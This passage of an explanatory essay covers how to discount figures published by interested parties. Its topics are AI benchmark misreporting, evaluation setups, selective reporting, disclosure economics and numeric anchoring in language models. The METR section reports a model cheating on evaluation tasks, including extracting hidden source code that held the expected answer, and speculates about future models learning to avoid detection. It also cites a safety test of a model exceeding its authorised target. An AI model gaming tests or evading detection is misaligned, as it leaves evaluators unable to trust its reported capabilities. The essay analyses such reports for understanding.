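| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
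| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For the seven scores that developers reported themselves, the mean gap is 1.1 points.

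This is good evidence against gross misreporting, but it doesn't rule out a small bias. Epoch AI's test would have detected an overstatement only if it was at least about 4 to 6 points. The average of the seven gaps has a standard error of about 1 point, so the true average could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 3 points. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, which would happen about 6% of the time if the gaps were due to chance. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer.

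Some of the agreement may result from how evaluators test the models. Many companies host open models, whose files anyone can download, and some host them badly. Epoch AI explains in its newsletter that evaluators often have to try different hosts until they can reproduce known scores. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a score obtained by switching hosts until it matches the developer's is no longer independent of it.

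A broader comparison found a larger gap. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a SPAR project by research fellow Sam Donahue, matched 194 developer-reported scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark, using data up to 21 March 2026. The developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

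The project has serious limits. Language models matched the names of models and benchmarks across sources, and a single model did the checking. Only 15 benchmarks had enough overlapping scores. The project's own audit listed 27 problems, including arbitrary thresholds for outliers and a bias in which versions of a model it compared. SPAR's *How We Built This* also presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0. Since the gaps skew upward, a few large ones probably account for much of the mean.

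The 5 points probably also include differences in setup. Many of the independent scores come from a tester that uses the same setup for every model, while developers choose their own tools and prompts. Setup matters little on a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond but can matter a lot on programming tests.

Knowing the average gap does little to correct a single score. If the 194 pairs are independent, the width of the interval implies that gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so subtracting 5 from every reported score would reduce the typical error only from about 12 points to 11.

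Most scores have no independent counterpart. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected results for nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark, and found that 98.2% came from one party only. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold does not account for chance, however. Two honestly reported scores with standard errors of 2.5 points each would differ by more than 5 points about one time in six.

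### Favourable setups

A model's score depends on the prompt, the tools and the software that runs it, called the harness or scaffold. Epoch AI tested an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and settings and got scores from 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

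A developer can also test its own model under better conditions than rival models. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after letting it reason step by step. According to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the method OpenAI used for the other models.

*One prompt is not enough*, by Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), measures how much the choice of prompt can change the scores of six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can search or sort them by meaning. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran each model on 11 tasks, with about 40 reasonable prompts per task, and compared the results with the published scores. For most models, the published scores were higher than the median prompt's. But on three tasks, the published scores for the BGE family of models were far below what an ordinary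 prompt would give, so a reader who discounted every score would have made those less accurate.

One of the BGE models rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. A party that chose the best prompts for its favourite and the worst for the rest could put any of the six models first. These are small models, and the results may not carry over to chatbots. A high score with one prompt can be legitimate if the developer trained the model to expect that prompt and tells users about it.

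Developers seldom run their competitors' models themselves. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open models. Only 8 reran the rival models under one setup, while 22 copied at least some of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation, and 4 described more than one training run or gave the spread between runs. Language models coded the reports and no human has checked their work, though a script confirmed that their supporting quotations were real.

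Copied scores can favour either side, and an independent rerun can be unfair too. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and evaluators who count those as wrong answers will underestimate the model. MiniMax, a developer, reports a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. When an independent score is lower than the developer's, the reader should check that the tester ran the model properly.

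### Reporting the best of several runs

Chance alone inflates a score if the developer tries several setups and reports the best. Suppose five setups are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, about what Epoch AI had on GPQA Diamond. On average, the highest of five independent draws from a bell curve is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will average about 1.16 × 2.5 = 2.9 points too high. The best of two would be 1.4 points too high, and the best of ten would be 3.8. If the developer runs an equally good rival model only once, the rival will look worse five times out of six.

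The inflation is smaller when the runs share errors. All five setups usually run on the same questions, and if half the variance comes from how well those questions happen to suit the model, the best of five is about 2.1 points too high.

Setups can also differ in quality, in which case the gain is partly real. Suppose the setups' true scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the same as the noise. The best of five will then score about 4.1 points above the average setup. Half of that gain is luck and will disappear in the next run, but anyone who uses the winning setup will get the other half.

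The mean gap of 1.1 points on GPQA Diamond suggests that developers were not routinely reporting the best of many runs, though it is consistent with reporting the best of two. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had raised scores by having the model answer each question many times and submitting the most common answer. Such a score would be genuine, but a user who asks each question once shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

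### ARC-AGI-3 under two setups

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to work out. The 100% score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the model scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

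ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups for an earlier version, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. On the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. On the adapted one, its hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and software condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, and the adapted scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%. Picking the best level therefore added less than 2 points over the average, while changing the setup added 37.

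That summer, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had objected that the standard setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew long. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from this argument, but it is a good one, because customers who use ChatGPT get both fixes. ARC Prize now publishes both results, using the standard setup to compare models under the same conditions and the adapted one to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

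The choice of setup can change which company is ahead. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. On the standard setup, Fable leads by about 9 points. It scores 79%, according to another of Mowshowitz's posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Comparing scores from different setups causes worse mistakes. The same list has GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points, but only the July score came from the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on that setup, so the model's own improvement was about 55 points. A reader who dismissed the 99.95% as a product of the setup would miss that large gain.

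### Choosing which tests to report

Developers decide which scores to announce, and they rarely choose the same ones. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, by Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), catalogues 231 benchmarks from 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, gathered 5,371 scores that developers had reported on 148 benchmarks, covering only 10.3% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

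Gaps like these don't prove that developers hide bad results. Some models only write code or only handle text, and older tests become too easy to be worth running. Baack and colleagues also counted only public announcements, leaving out the longer technical documents that often contain more scores.

Still, selective reporting can make a model look much better than an equally good rival. Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the difference between them varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer announces only the five best results, its model will appear to lead by about 5 points. All five leads may be real, in which case rerunning those tests would confirm them, even though the model is no better across the full set.

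An average over many benchmarks can mislead for a similar reason. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* examined ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader's advantage was too small to matter, was inconsistent across tasks or depended on particular datasets.

Readers can sometimes tell which score a developer has left out. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. By the unravelling argument, this is weak evidence that the model scored poorly, but OpenAI may have had another reason for leaving the result out, such as not having run the test.

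### From the test to real work

A model can do well on a properly run, fairly chosen test and still disappoint on real work. According to a summary of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, roughly half of benchmarks test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without clearly defining them, and only half include an argument that they measure what they should. ARC Prize says that its own games, unlike most of what people do, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

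The order of models on a benchmark seems more reliable than their scores. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* reports that scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on its successor, SWE-bench Pro, while the ranking stayed the same. *Benchmaxxed AI Models*, a page by the benchmark-tracking company LLM Stats, compares developers' programming scores for 49 models with verified scores and users' votes, and reports a correlation of 0.79. Because the company measures each model against the overall trend, it can find developers who exaggerate more than others, but not exaggeration that they all share.

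Models can also earn points by cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

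| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The estimate of about 11 hours, with cheating counted as failure, is the most useful of the three for a customer who wants working software. But it may be too low for someone worried about what the model is capable of, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

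### When a developer wants a low number

Customers and investors like high capability scores, while regulators and the public want evidence that a model is safe. A developer therefore has reasons to overstate capability and understate risk, sometimes in the same document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It also reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new safety test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

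Both kinds of result can be accurate, but the reader should look for opposite errors in them. A developer that wants a high score will give the model good tools and plenty of attempts. One that wants to show that its model can't do something dangerous has reason to do neither. The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a plain setup can understate a model's ability. The best-of-five calculation also works in reverse, so the lowest of five equally good risk estimates would be about 2.9 points too low.

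A result of 0% also needs to be corrected for the number of trials. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. METR wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It took some comfort in OpenAI having detected and disclosed Sol's misbehaviour.

Outside testers have interests too. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information. When its own measurement proved unreliable, METR also relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. Treating METR's judgment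 and OpenAI's scores as separate sources therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a different interest because the US is competing with China. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about 8 months behind the frontier on the benchmarks CAISI chose. That choice matters because *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the measure. But an interest doesn't always produce a hostile finding. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, called its GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it was probably the most capable open model overall when it came out.

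### Four separate corrections

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 84% on a programming benchmark and a rival model scored 80%, after trying five setups for its own model and only one for the rival.

The reader should subtract at most a point from the score for misreporting, and could reasonably subtract nothing. If nobody has rerun the test, she should be less sure of the score, but that is no reason to subtract more.

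To correct for the setup, she should subtract about 2.9 points if the five setups were equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. That alone cuts the lead from 4 points to about 1, which could easily be chance. If an independent tester has run both models properly in a setup like the one she would use, she should use those scores without either correction. If she only wants to guess what such a tester would find, she can use the 5-point average from the matched pairs as a rough substitute for both corrections, with an uncertainty of about 11 points.

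Selective reporting should make her doubt that the model is better in general, but it is no reason to change the 84%. Before reading the announcement, she should list the benchmarks that matter to her. Suppose she lists ten, and the developer reports a 4-point lead on each of three and publishes nothing on the other seven. She could assume no lead on those seven, which makes the average lead 1.2 points.

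No standard discount converts a benchmark score into usefulness at work, so she can try the model on 50 of her own recent tasks, counting a task as solved only if the result does the job. If it solves 30, her estimate is 60%, with a standard error of about 7 points. She shouldn't apply the other three corrections to this estimate, because she chose the tasks, ran them in her own setup and counted the results herself.

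## Combining numbers from several interested parties

A reader who can't test a product herself may be able to find a second number from a party with a different interest. A buyer's figure can help reveal bias in a seller's figure, but a second seller's may be biased in the same way.

### When competition brings out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the information is verifiable, so the parties can withhold it but can't falsify it. A sophisticated reader who knows the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition, because she can infer that whatever a party withholds is unfavorable to it. Competition is not enough in general for an unsophisticated reader, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently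 opposed.

Suppose a council is thinking of buying an old cinema, and a surveyor has scored the building's condition between 0 and 100. The owner wants the council to believe the condition is good, a campaign group wants it to believe the condition is bad, and both have the survey. A naive council assumes the score is 50 until somebody produces the report. If the score is 70, the owner produces the report, and if it is 30, the campaigners do. Either way, the council learns the score without having to suspect anybody. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the condition for this result, which is that whatever the truth is, somebody who can reveal it wants it known.

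Commercial rivals often fail this condition. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies, each with a drug that works well for any given patient with a 20% chance. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug works for them, or tell them nothing. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working is above 50%. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both reveal, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent. If each could also publish results for the other's drug, revealing everything about both drugs would be an equilibrium. A reader comparing rival products should therefore look for what each company has published about the other's product.

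Adding a second source can even lead the first to disclose less. Suppose a company knows that its product deserves a score of 50, readers will assume 40 if it stays silent, and publishing the evidence costs the equivalent of 10 points. The company is just willing to publish. If it then learns that a second source will probably raise readers' estimate to 45 anyway, publishing gains it only 5 points, so it stays silent. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that this effect can leave a reader worse off with two sources than with one, even if the sources have opposite interests.

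The effect reverses when hiding evidence is what costs money. In 2015, for example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A company that expects others to reveal part of the truth has less to gain from hiding the rest, so in this version of the model an extra source always helps.

### Like and opposed biases

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a reader who consults two biased experts in turn and can't verify their claims. She never gains by consulting both if they lean the same way, but always does if they lean in opposite directions, and letting them rebut each other can bring out the whole truth. However, both experts in the model know the truth, so the second can help only by limiting how far the first can mislead her. Real experts make separate random errors, so a second expert with the same bias can still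 help, because averaging their numbers cancels some of those errors.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) found that two biased experts can usually reveal everything if the reader has more than one question. Suppose a ministry sets budgets for roads and railways. One adviser agrees with the ministry about roads but wants 60 million too much for rail. The other agrees about rail but wants 60 million too much for roads. The ministry can follow the first on roads and the second on rail, because neither adviser gains by misleading it about the budget on which it follows them.

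The method also works if both advisers are biased about both budgets, as long as their biases are not proportional. Suppose the first wants to move 45 million from roads to rail, and the second wants an extra 45 million for each. The first agrees with the ministry on the total, and the second agrees with it on the difference between the two budgets. If the first recommends a total of 300 million and the second recommends 40 million more for rail than for roads, the ministry should spend 130 million on roads and 170 million on rail.

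The ministry has to know which way each adviser leans. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) shows that full revelation is still possible with some uncertainty about the direction and size of the biases, but the conditions are technical.

### Opposed advisers in the laboratory

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested whether people can do this. In each group of three, two advisers saw a secret point on each of two circles, and each adviser recommended a point on both circles. The third player saw the recommendations, knew both advisers' biases, and chose the final points. Each player earned $20 if the choice matched their ideal, and lost $8 for every 45 degrees it was off, down to a minimum of $5. The advisers' ideals lay about 60 degrees from the secret points. The third player could expect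 $5.86 if they learned nothing from the advice, and would earn $20 if they worked out the secret points.

When each adviser was unbiased on one of the circles, just under a quarter of the final choices were exactly right, out of 129,600 possibilities, and many more were close. When the players had to combine the advice across circles, as in the example with the total and the difference, they did much worse. Most advisers exaggerated in the direction of their own interest in every version, and a player who understood the game could have corrected for this. The players did worse because they treated the circles as two unrelated problems.

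Within each circle, players used the advice fairly shrewdly. If the advisers were biased in opposite directions, players took a weighted average that favored the less biased adviser. If both were biased in the same direction, many took the recommendation that seemed least exaggerated and subtracted a fixed amount from it.

Players do worse when they don't know the biases. Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran a game with a single question and two advisers whose preferences were private. The advisers exaggerated more as the game went on, and communication broke down. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* reports an experiment in which more extreme biases reduced the information that got through. These are artificial games, and Vespa and Wilson's players could win at most $40. Real experts often have reputations to protect and past numbers that a reader can check, so they may exaggerate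 less.

### Agreement among parties on the same side

Four sellers who agree are less convincing than they look. Suppose a reader has four reports, each with noise that has a standard deviation of 10, and her uncertainty about the shading is also 10. If each seller shades independently, both kinds of error partly cancel in the average. If all four shade by the same unknown amount, only the noise does:

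variance with separate shading = (W + S) / n

variance with shared shading = W + S / n

As in the basic calculation, W is the variance of the shading and S is the variance of the noise. The number of reports is n.

| Number of reports | Standard deviation, separate shading | Standard deviation, shared shading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 |

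A set of n reports is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports in the set. Here ρ is 0.5, because half of each report's variance is shared, so four reports are as informative as 1.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be only as informative as 2. If the sellers have track records, the reader can estimate ρ from the correlation between their past errors.

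In the basic calculation, a reader who would have guessed 80 saw a figure of 120 and raised her estimate to 97. If four sellers' figures average 120, she should raise it to 99 if their shading is shared and to 102 if it is separate. Mistaking shared shading for separate shading would therefore make her estimate only 3 too high. The bigger danger is overconfidence, because she would think her typical error is 6.7 when it is about 10.

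Publishers are likely to shade their numbers in the same direction when they face the same rule or want the same thing from the same readers. Euro-area governments, for example, all had to meet the 3% deficit limit. In *Experts*, a philosophical paper about how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) warns that a whole research field may exaggerate its findings to outsiders to protect its funding. A second opinion from inside the field will not reveal the exaggeration.

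### The midpoint between opponents

The midpoint between a seller's number and a buyer's number favours whichever party exaggerates more. Suppose the seller says 120 and the buyer says 80, so the midpoint is 100. If the seller's past numbers have been 15 too high on average and the buyer's have been 5 too low, the corrected figures are 105 and 85, and their average is 95. The midpoint is off by half the difference between the two exaggerations, so it is right only if both parties exaggerate by the same amount.

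Even the estimate of 95 is right only if the two corrected figures are equally reliable. Suppose the noise in each figure has a standard deviation of 5, but the shading has a standard deviation of 10 for the seller and 5 for the buyer. The total variance is then 125 for the seller's figure and 50 for the buyer's, so the buyer's figure should get two and a half times as much weight, which lowers the estimate to about 91.

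A reader who is known to split the difference also encourages both sides to exaggerate. If the seller asks for 140 instead of 120, the midpoint rises by 10. Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for some salary disputes, discourages exaggeration because the arbitrator must choose one side's figure, so an extreme demand is likely to lose.

The gap between the corrected figures is also informative. If each has a standard deviation of about 14, as a single report does in the table above, a gap of 20 is ordinary, but a gap of 60 would be very unusual. The reader should then find the cause before averaging them. One party may have started shading more, or the two may be estimating different things, as with the two definitions of company earnings.

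### Several numbers from one source

If one publisher copies another's number, both numbers have the same random error as well as the same shading, so the second adds nothing. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but counting the followers doesn't make the guru's opinion more credible.

A follower's agreement may be worthless as evidence even if the follower doesn't copy every figure. If a trade magazine repeats 80% of a company's figures, right or wrong, its agreement doesn't change the odds that a figure is correct. If it repeats 80% of the correct figures but only 40% of the wrong ones, its agreement doubles those odds. Goldman describes two ways a second source can add evidence. It can make its own observation, or it can examine the first source's reasoning closely enough that it would have caught a mistake.

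Readers can check whether two numbers are independent by tracing each one to whoever measured it. Several motoring publications reported the road range of the BYD Atto 3, but only the Australian Automobile Association had driven the car around the circuit. If publishers don't name their sources, publication dates can help, because a number can't have been copied from one published later. Shared oddities, such as the same unusual rounding, outdated definition or arithmetic mistake, also suggest a common source.

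Numbers can also agree too well. If four reports have independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, the chance that all four fall within 4 points of each other is less than 1%, even if their shading is identical. Agreement that close suggests copying, or at least a shared model or dataset.

Some dependence between publishers can't be detected from their numbers. Goldman points out that two experts in the same field often take their views from a third, even if neither has influenced the other. An analyst may also have moved a forecast towards a company's guidance without repeating it. The reader can ask whether a publisher would have given a different number if the first one published had been different. If so, she should count the two numbers as little more than one.

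When several published numbers come from the same source, anyone combining them should keep the original and drop the copies. A few independent sources can then outweigh a much larger group that copied a single source.

### Numbers against the publisher's interest

A number that hurts its publisher is usually stronger evidence than one that helps. Goldman cites a comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Suppose 38% of the drugs in both groups deserved an unfavourable verdict. Before reading a study, a reader should give a drug a 62% chance of deserving a favourable verdict. A favourable company-sponsored study raises that chance to 65% at most (62/95). If company-sponsored studies hardly ever criticise a drug that deserves praise, an unfavourable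 one should leave her nearly certain that the drug is poor value.

The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from shading. Companies may also leave bad results unpublished, or commission studies only of their most promising drugs, in which case more of the favourable verdicts are correct.

A number that hurts its publisher's case may still be shaded in the publisher's favor. Suppose a seller whose valuations usually run 15 too high values a machine at 70, when the reader expected 80. The reader should still subtract 15, which leaves 55. Combining 55 with the 80 she expected, using the uncertainties from the basic calculation, lowers her estimate to about 63. Similarly, if a seller admits that a roof needs $20,000 of work, the bill will probably be at least that much.

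Because readers trust admissions, publishers have a reason to stage them. The simplest way is to admit a small fault next to a large claim. A carmaker might concede that its car charges slowly, which every reviewer has noticed, in the hope that buyers will then believe its range figure. The admission is good evidence about charging but almost none about range, since a company with an inflated range figure could make the same admission just as easily.

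A publisher can also admit what readers were about to learn anyway. Kartik and colleagues mention a model in which a manager releases bad news early to avoid penalties for staying silent. The news may be accurate, but its early release is no reason to trust the manager's next forecast.

Other numbers, such as low earnings forecasts and low auction estimates, may look like admissions only because the reader has the wrong audience in mind. A publisher could also let a much worse figure leak first, so that the official one comes as a relief, or pay an apparent opponent to endorse its number. Before giving extra weight to an unwelcome number, the reader should check who paid for it and whether the publisher lost anything by publishing it.

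## How far a stated number pulls a language model's estimate

When a language model values a painting or forecasts a company's earnings, its prompt often contains someone else's figure. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how such figures affect people's estimates, and researchers have adapted those experiments to language models.

### The wheel and the house

In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, as Valencia-Clavijo (2025) recounts in *Anchors in the Machine*. The anchoring index divides the shift in the estimates by the gap between the stated numbers:

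anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 = 0.36

An index of 0 means the stated number had no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as much as the number did.

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had students and estate agents tour a house and gave them information packs with different asking prices. Both groups gave the house a higher value when the asking price was higher, though few of the agents said they had relied on it. Past sale prices seem to influence bidders at art auctions in a similar way.

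The right index for the wheel is 0, because a spin carries no information about the United Nations. An asking price does carry some information, since the owner knows the house, so a valuer should move towards it to some extent. In the basic calculation, raising the published number by 10 raises the corrected estimate by 10w, so the right index is simply the weight w. Suppose again that a published number has noise with a standard deviation of 10, and that the uncertainty about its shading is also 10. The right index then depends on how much the reader already knows:

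| Standard deviation of the reader's own guess | Right index |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Only the part of the index above this level is anchoring. The index also can't show whether a reader has allowed for average shading. A reader who subtracts 15 from every published number has the same index as one who subtracts nothing, because the 15 cancels when we compare the high number with the low one.

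### Known facts and invented quantities

In September 2026, Bose reported results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that resemble the top and bottom rows of this table. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was 0. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01 across six versions of the instructions. On 3% to 4% of these questions, however, the model rejected an implausibly small number and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

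The model may have been rational to rely on the only number available, as Bose says. People move part of the way toward a stated number even when they have some knowledge of their own. We don't know whether the model would do the same, because the test included no questions that it could partly answer. The test also covered only one model.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, from November 2026, varied the stated source of a number while keeping the number the same. For each of 50 factual questions, the prompt gave a model a number either 50% above the true answer or a third below it. Some prompts presented the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and others as a figure from a reliable reference source. The table gives the average index, calculated in logarithms, with 95% intervals.

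| Model | "Random" number | "Reliable" number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
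| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

The results for the last two models are too noisy to interpret. Random numbers barely changed the other models' estimates, but most of the questions were probably easy for those models. In a small pilot without any stated number, they answered correctly 70% to 85% of the time. The test therefore can't show how far a random number would pull their estimates on questions they couldn't answer.

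GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates moved almost halfway towards the number when it came from a "reliable" source. This made their answers worse, because the number was always wrong. It was not necessarily a mistake, though, because how far an estimate should move depends on the source's accuracy, which the prompt did not give. Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates barely moved at high effort, perhaps because more reasoning led it to rely on its own knowledge. The difference between its two effort settings is suggestive at best, since their intervals overlap slightly.

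### Results from older models

Earlier models were easier to sway with irrelevant numbers. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions written with help from another model, DeepSeek-R1. Sixty questions followed Tversky and Kahneman's two steps, such as asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. The researchers counted a question as anchored if high and low numbers led to significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4, the bottom of the 0.4 to 0.6 range they cite for people.

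The other 40 questions came after an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." One of these questions counted as anchored if the sentence changed the answer by more than 20% on average and the change was statistically significant.

The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, to about 61% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny one. For GPT-4o it was 37% on the two-step questions but only 13% on those with an irrelevant sentence. Some of the movement on the two-step questions may be justified. People don't usually ask whether a quantity is above or below an absurd figure, so the 2,500 is a hint.

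The measures may also exaggerate anchoring in the weakest models. Both ignore the direction of the change, so a model that moves away from the stated number can count as anchored. On the slot-machine questions, a model whose answers vary a lot between runs will easily pass the 20% threshold, although the significance test partly guards against this.

Valencia-Clavijo tested six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on questions similar to the one about African countries. He calculated the probability that each model gave to every percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting answers. Changing the stated number from 10 to 65 raised the typical model's estimate by about 7 points, an index of 0.13. That is well below the 0.36 for people, but the questions were different.

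### Tracing the effect inside a model

Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, using ten questions where the model had shown anchoring. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted version, then copied internal values from the first run into the second, one place at a time, to see which restored the original answer. The stated number and the words "higher" and "lower" had a noticeable influence only in the first half of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation). The researchers concluded that anchoring is shallow and that later reasoning might weaken it.

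The layers in which a stated number affects a model's estimate may differ between models. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B 100 estimation questions, each with nine possible answers and preceded by a sentence about a slot machine showing a number. They traced which internal connections made the model favor that number more, relative to the correct answer. They found the effect mainly in the earlier layers of Llama, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen.

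The slot machine's number shifted Qwen's answers much more than Llama's. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a low number moved the average answer down by 14% of the range of options, and a high number moved it up by 20%. For the equivalent Llama model, the shifts were 6% and 2%. If the low and high numbers mark the ends of the range, these shifts correspond to indices of about 0.34 for Qwen and 0.09 for Llama.

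Owusu and colleagues found that high and low numbers affected the model's estimate through mostly the same connections. About two thirds of the 5% of connections that mattered most for high numbers were also in the top 5% for low numbers. A repair for numbers that are too high might therefore also work for numbers that are too low, but it might not survive further training. In the basic version of Qwen, the top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of the effect of a low number, while the top connections from the instruction-trained version accounted for only 29% of it.

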